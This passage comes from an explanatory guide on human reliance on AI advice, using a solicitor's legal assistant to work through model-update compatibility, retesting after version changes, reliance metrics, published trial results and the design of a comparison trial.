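| Termination, which she no longer checks | 100 of 100 right | 92 of 100 right |
| Indemnities, which she checks | 80 of 100 right | 94 of 100 right |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 93% |
| Errors she catches | 20 | 6 |
| Errors she acts on | 0 | 8 |

The new version makes fewer errors, but she now acts on eight of them instead of none. She sees only the indemnity errors, which have fallen from 20 to six, so she will trust the assistant more. Some of that trust will carry over to its advice on New York law.

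Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, created this problem in a game. Players decided whether objects were defective by either accepting advice from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time, or giving up earnings for an answer that was certain to be right. Players earned four cents when they accepted right advice and lost 16 when they accepted wrong advice, so always accepting it would earn them nothing on average. To make money, they had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

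Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for some players. These players did better if the new version made no new kinds of error, for example if it failed only on small blue squares. If it failed on objects the old version had got right, they did worse than players who kept the old 80% version, because they had to relearn when to accept Marvin's advice. They could relearn because the game showed them the result of every choice. The solicitor doesn't get this feedback on termination answers she no longer checks.

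Bansal and colleagues measure the *compatibility* of an update as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version keeps:

compatibility = questions both versions get right ÷ questions the old version gets right

If the new version in the example keeps all 80 right answers on indemnities, its compatibility is still about 96% (172 ÷ 180), even though all eight lost answers are ones she no longer checks. The designer should calculate compatibility separately for the tasks users check and the tasks they don't.

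On three real prediction problems, including hospital deaths and loan defaults, models that Bansal and colleagues retrained on more data had compatibility scores of only 40% to 76%. The lowest figure is hard to interpret, because a model that loses 60% of the old one's right answers can be more accurate only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time. Still, ordinary retraining clearly didn't preserve the old right answers. The researchers propose penalizing the new model during training for errors on cases the old model got right. This increased compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but increasing it further meant losing more accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to individual users. Someone who builds an assistant on another company's model usually can't retrain it, but may be able to choose when to switch to a new one.

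### How language models change between versions

Language models also lose right answers when they are updated. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive versions of small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points in each pair. But on one set of programming problems, each new version failed on 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old version had solved. The leading commercial models are much larger and may lose a different share.

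Going back to an older model can lose correct answers that the update gained. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Under one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

Updates can also remove helpful behavior that nobody requested. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families made the models worse in 22.9% of cases. Large losses were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't state. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce answers that were easy to skim. If the solicitor's assistant has always mentioned exceptions to a New York rule without being told to, the next version may stop. The designer should write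 such requirements into the assistant's instructions and test for them.

The designer may not know that the model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Requesting a specific version may not prevent such changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a model's behaviour changed between June and August although the researchers had requested the same version throughout. One part of the bias they were measuring halved while another stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. Release notes are little help because providers rarely disclose what has got worse, according to *Test Before You Deploy*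 (2026).

The designer still needs answers marked right or wrong to find those that an update has made wrong. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs, such as the new model's low confidence in an answer, and none worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because the old model gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right.

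### Retesting after a change

The designer can put the 60 New York questions to the new version and compare it with the old one question by question. Suppose this is the result:

| Kind of question | Old version right | Lost | Gained | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a clause means | 27 of 30 | 6 | 1 | 22 of 30 |
| Whether a court would enforce it | 9 of 30 | 2 | 13 | 20 of 30 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 | 14 | 42 of 60 |

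Although accuracy has risen from 60% to 70%, the solicitor's costs would rise if she kept her rule of acting on answers about meaning and referring questions about enforceability. With 50 of each a month, she would act on about 13 wrong answers instead of five. At £3,000 a mistake and £500 an opinion, her monthly cost would rise from £40,000 to £65,000. Both kinds of answer are now below the break-even accuracy of 83%, so the cheapest option with the new version is to refer every question. That would cost £50,000 a month, which is £10,000 more than using the old version with the old rule.

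These numbers are too small to settle the matter. If the two versions were equally good on meaning, a split at least as uneven as six to one would still occur about one time in eight, so the specialist should mark more of those questions before the designer decides. To save money, the designer can send the specialist only the answers whose substance has changed, plus any doubtful ones.

Some answers change by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when the researchers repeated the questions. Running the old version twice shows how much change to expect without any update.

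*Test Before You Deploy* proposes grouping the test questions by type of risk and holding back an update for review if the score for any group falls below a set limit. For this assistant, the groups should include New York questions that users act on and English questions that they have stopped checking. A smaller test every month would help catch changes that the provider hasn't announced.

If the provider switches versions before the test is finished, the designer should remove "36 of 60" from the screen, since it describes a model the solicitor is no longer using. Until there is a new figure, the assistant should refer all New York questions and ask her to resume checking termination clauses. If the new version then stays, the notice should begin with what got worse, because the news of an update may raise her trust by itself:

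> **We have used a new model since 4 May, and all New York questions should go to a specialist for now.** The new model is worse at explaining what a New York clause means (22 of 30 answers were right, down from 27) but better at judging whether a court would enforce one (20 of 30, up from 9). It is not accurate enough at either task for you to act on its answers without a specialist.

The firm's New York attorney needs a different notice. She can catch these errors herself, so hers should begin with how the new version performed on English law.

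## Measuring whether users trust the right answers

The usual evidence that a change to a label, referral rule or update notice has worked is that users rate the assistant more highly, use it more often or accept more of its answers. All three can happen even when the solicitor acts on more wrong answers about New York than before.

### Why ratings, use and agreement are not enough

Trust ratings only partly predict whether people agree with an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI and more willingness to rely on it agreed with its advice more often, but the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in agreement. People who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, so a design that gets the solicitor to open the cited cases might lower its own ratings.

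Asking users whether they check answers doesn't measure whether they trust the right ones. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students and frequent chatbot users. Two-thirds said they double-checked information before acting on it, and saying so had almost no correlation with reported trust in the chatbot (0.01). When Pyae left out five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation became −0.12, so a weak link is possible. The survey relied on self-reports, so it can't show whether people actually checked.

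Rates of use and agreement at least measure behaviour, but they count wrong answers as well as right ones. Eight of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report how often people agreed with the AI, and eight report how often they switched to its answer. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, agreement rose and fell with the AI's performance while judgements on unfamiliar items stayed close to chance.

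Even the accuracy of final decisions can be a misleading measure of whether users trust the right answers. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of an AI that is right on 70% of yes-or-no decisions. A person who accepts all its advice is right 70% of the time, and one who rejects all of it is right 30% of the time. By the same arithmetic, someone who accepts half the advice at random is right 50% of the time, and someone who accepts 90% at random is right 66% of the time. A design that raised random acceptance from 50% to 90% would therefore raise accuracy by 16 points without helping anyone recognise a wrong answer.

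### Comparing two designs

A better test is whether the solicitor acts on right answers more often than on wrong ones. A specialist has to mark the answers on New York law, and the solicitor must decide whether to act on them without seeing the marks. Otherwise the test would measure how well she follows the specialist.

Suppose she gets 100 New York questions, of which the assistant answers 60 correctly. She can act on each answer or refer the question. These are her decisions under two designs:

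| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she acts on | 54 of 60 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Wrong answers she acts on | 34 of 40 (85%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Difference between the two rates | 5 points | 50 points |
| Questions she refers | 12 | 40 |

Under design A, she acts on wrong answers almost as often as on right ones. With 100 questions, the 5-point difference is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so she may not be distinguishing right answers from wrong ones at all. Under design B, the difference is between about 33 and 67 points. Design A still looks better on the usual measures, because she acts on 88 answers under it and only 60 under design B.

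The number of errors she acts on falls from 34 to 12, but only about half of that fall comes from better choices. Acting on 60 answers instead of 88 would prevent about 11 errors even if she picked them at random. A designer who reported only the fall in errors would credit design B for making her more cautious as well as more discerning.

### When the better design costs more

Design B prevents 22 errors and adds 28 referrals. If an error costs *L* on average and a referral costs *c*, B is cheaper than A when

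22*L* > 28*c*, or *L* > 1.27*c*

At £500 a referral, B is therefore cheaper if an average error costs more than about £636. The designer should also compare both with the simplest policies, which are to act on everything and to refer everything:

| Cost of an error | Act on everything | Design A | Design B | Refer everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | £20,000 | £23,000 | £26,000 | £50,000 |
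| £1,500 | £60,000 | £57,000 | £38,000 | £50,000 |
| £3,000 | £120,000 | £108,000 | £56,000 | £50,000 |

Design A is never the cheapest of the four, whatever an error costs. Design B is cheapest when an error costs between about £714 and £2,500. At the £3,000 used in earlier examples, B costs barely half as much as A, but referring everything would save the firm another £6,000, so a design that improves on the previous one may still not be good enough to use.

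The cost of a referral should include the loss from delay as well as the fee. If a deal closes tonight and the specialist needs two days, the cost may be well above £500.

### Measures that use the person's first answer

Many researchers use a pair of measures from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. The person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

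relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) ÷ (first answer wrong, advice right)

relative self-reliance = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) ÷ (first answer right, advice wrong)

Each bracket is a number of cases. Suppose the solicitor answers 200 English questions. In nine of them, her first answer is wrong and the advice is right, and she accepts the advice in six of them. Her relative AI reliance is 6 ÷ 9, or 67%. In another 19, her first answer is right and the advice is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 17 of them. Her relative self-reliance is 17 ÷ 19, or 89%.

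Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the advice matches the user's first answer. If the solicitor first answers yes, the assistant also says yes, and her final answer is yes, nobody can tell whether she relied on the assistant or on herself.

Reporting relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately is useful because a design can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only highlighted features of the case, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in the 200-person experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance.

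The measures work less well on New York law, where the solicitor's first answer may be a guess. Suppose all 100 questions have yes-or-no answers and she starts by guessing at random. She will disagree with about 30 of the assistant's 60 right answers and 20 of its 40 wrong ones. If she then switches to its answer in 70% of disagreements, without any idea which answers are right, the results are:

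- relative AI reliance: 21 of 30, or 70%
- relative self-reliance: 6 of 20, or 30%

Her 30% comes from keeping six lucky guesses, so it doesn't show that she can resist bad advice. When a person switches at random, the two percentages add up to 100, so only a total above 100 is a sign of judgement.

The formulas also leave out the other 20 wrong answers, which matched her guesses. She may well be most likely to act on those, because the assistant seems to have confirmed her view. The formulas also don't account for referrals, which she ought to make when she doesn't know the answer.

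Schemmer and colleagues developed the measures for tasks on which people can detect some of the AI's errors. They write that if errors are random and undetectable, people should simply follow the AI when it does better than they do on average. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may stick to a first answer they have given, and that in real work they often don't give one. The designer can use the measures for English questions, and for New York questions on which the solicitor has shown some knowledge. For other New York questions, the shares of right and wrong answers she acts on are more informative.

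### Relying too much or choosing badly

If the solicitor acts on too many wrong answers, she may be accepting too many answers in general, or accepting a reasonable number but the wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems. They define a person's reliance level as how often she follows the AI when its answer differs from hers, and compare three results:

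1. the best result anyone could expect by choosing well between the two answers in every case
2. the best result for someone who chooses just as well but has to follow the AI as often as this person did
3. the result this person actually got

The gap between 1 and 2 is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between 2 and 3 is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues measure both by the payoff from the decisions, because following the AI too often or too rarely does little harm when the human and the AI are about equally good.

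They applied this to the law school questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations didn't help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would not have addressed the main problem. The main estimate assumes that an ideal decision-maker could predict the outcome of every case in the data, which is generous, but a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

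The solicitor chooses between the assistant and a specialist instead of between the assistant and herself, but the same method works. Take the earlier referral example, in which half of the 100 questions were about what a clause means (90% right) and half about enforceability (30% right), and referring only the second half was cheapest. If the kind of question is all she has to go on, the losses at £3,000 an error and £500 a referral are:

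| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost | £108,000 | £56,000 |
| Lowest cost with the same number of referrals | £100,800 | £56,000 |
| Lowest cost with any number of referrals | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Reliance loss | £60,800 | £16,000 |
| Discrimination loss | £7,200 | £0 |

Under design A, nearly all the avoidable cost comes from acting on too many answers. Under design B, she chooses between answers as well as she can from the kind of question alone. Her results are what she would get by acting on all 50 answers about meaning and ignoring a fifth of the suggestions to refer enforceability questions. The designer should therefore try to get her to follow those suggestions. To bring the cost below £40,000, the designer would have to give her a way to tell which answers about enforceability are more likely to be right, such as a calibrated confidence score.

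### What trials have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest earlier evidence, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Differences are measured in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

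On average, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone got 81% of bird pictures right and the AI got 73%, while together they got 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people got 55% and the AI 73%, but together they got only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, the solicitor's results may resemble those for the bird pictures on English law and those for the hotel reviews on New York law.

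In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a similar overall result for generative AI. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

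This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That doesn't show the explanations helped people spot errors, because people also improve when they simply accept more advice from a good AI. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which gives some support to referring whole kinds of question. Both findings are exploratory, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

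Unlike those two analyses, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured how often people followed right and wrong advice. In its experiment, 400 participants answered two hard law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the law school questions was right half the time. Some participants saw the advice unaltered, and others saw one of three altered versions: the advice with a reminder to verify it, the advice with highlighting on words the model was unsure of, or an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

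These are the results for the law school questions on which people's first answers differed from the advice:

| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three changes reduced over-reliance, but highlighting and implied answers also seemed to make people follow less of the right advice. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the first column of percentages by the second. Only the reminder improved this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62, but not on the bean jars. They made 12 such comparisons, so one result with p = 0.04 could easily be luck. They warn that users may learn to ignore a reminder that appears on every answer.

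People's opinions would have been a poor guide here too. They rated the advice less helpful in all three altered versions, and on the law school questions their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected it.

The solicitor may do worse than these participants. Bo and colleagues wanted tasks that anyone could reason about, so they left out questions whose answers people either know or don't. Participants' first answers were right 36% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so participants had something to check the advice against.

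In a more recent trial, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so they did not get better at catching errors. The researchers caution against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

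Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported improvements in appropriate reliance, five reported harm and six found no clear effect. The changes that helped include offering a second opinion and making people think before they see the AI's answer. Most of the participants were laypeople, so a designer can't assume that either change would work for solicitors working on New York law.

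### A trial plan

To compare two designs for the solicitor's assistant, the designer needs English solicitors who have shown in an unaided test that they can't judge New York questions. A program randomly assigns each solicitor to design A or design B for the whole trial, because what she learned from one design could affect how she used the other.

Each solicitor works through 40 questions on English law and 20 on New York law over about a week. The English questions let her form an impression of the assistant and carry it over to the New York ones, as she would in ordinary work. The New York questions come from a bank of 60 that a specialist has newly marked, separate from the set used to derive the referral rule. In each set of 20, 12 of the assistant's answers are right and eight are wrong, to match its accuracy.

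For every New York question, the solicitor either acts on the answer or refers it, and she doesn't see any specialist's answer until the trial is over. Referrals must carry a penalty, or she will refer everything. Here, acting on a wrong answer could take six points off her bonus, and a referral could take off one.

The main measure is the share of right answers each solicitor acts on minus the share of wrong answers she acts on. The designer also calculates the total cost of each group's decisions and compares it with the cost of referring everything. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring scepticism, checking and reliance separately. The system can ask the solicitor whether she doubts an answer, then log whether she opens the source and whether she acts on the answer. If design B fails, these records may show whether she never doubted the wrong answers or doubted them but couldn't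 find the mistake.

The number of solicitors depends on how large an improvement the designer wants to detect. If results vary between solicitors with a standard deviation of 30 points, which a small pilot should check, these numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement:

| Improvement in the difference | Solicitors in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 141 |
| 15 points | 63 |
| 20 points | 36 |

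Fifteen points is a sensible target, since the reminder Bo and colleagues tested improved the difference by 17. About ten solicitors in each group would be enough to detect an improvement as large as the 45 points between designs A and B in the example, but few real changes are likely to work that well. Giving each solicitor more questions has limited benefit, because it doesn't reduce the differences between people.

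The designer should write down the main measure and the number of solicitors before starting, and stop when that many have finished. If the designer checks the data after each fifth is collected and stops at the first significant result, two equally good designs will appear to differ about 14% of the time. The questions are old and no client depends on the decisions, so there is little reason to stop early.

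Design B has failed, or needs more work, if any of these happens:

- The shares of right and wrong answers that solicitors act on fall by about the same amount, which means they have only become more cautious.
- Trust ratings rise but the difference between the two shares doesn't.
- Solicitors act on more wrong answers in their last ten New York questions than in their first ten, perhaps because they have begun to skip the referral suggestions.
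- At the firm's own costs, the group's decisions are more expensive than referring everything.

A week is too short to show whether solicitors will still follow the referral suggestions after six months. The firm can find out once design B is in use by looking at the New York questions that a program already picks at random for the specialist. This works only if the system records what each solicitor decided before the specialist replied.
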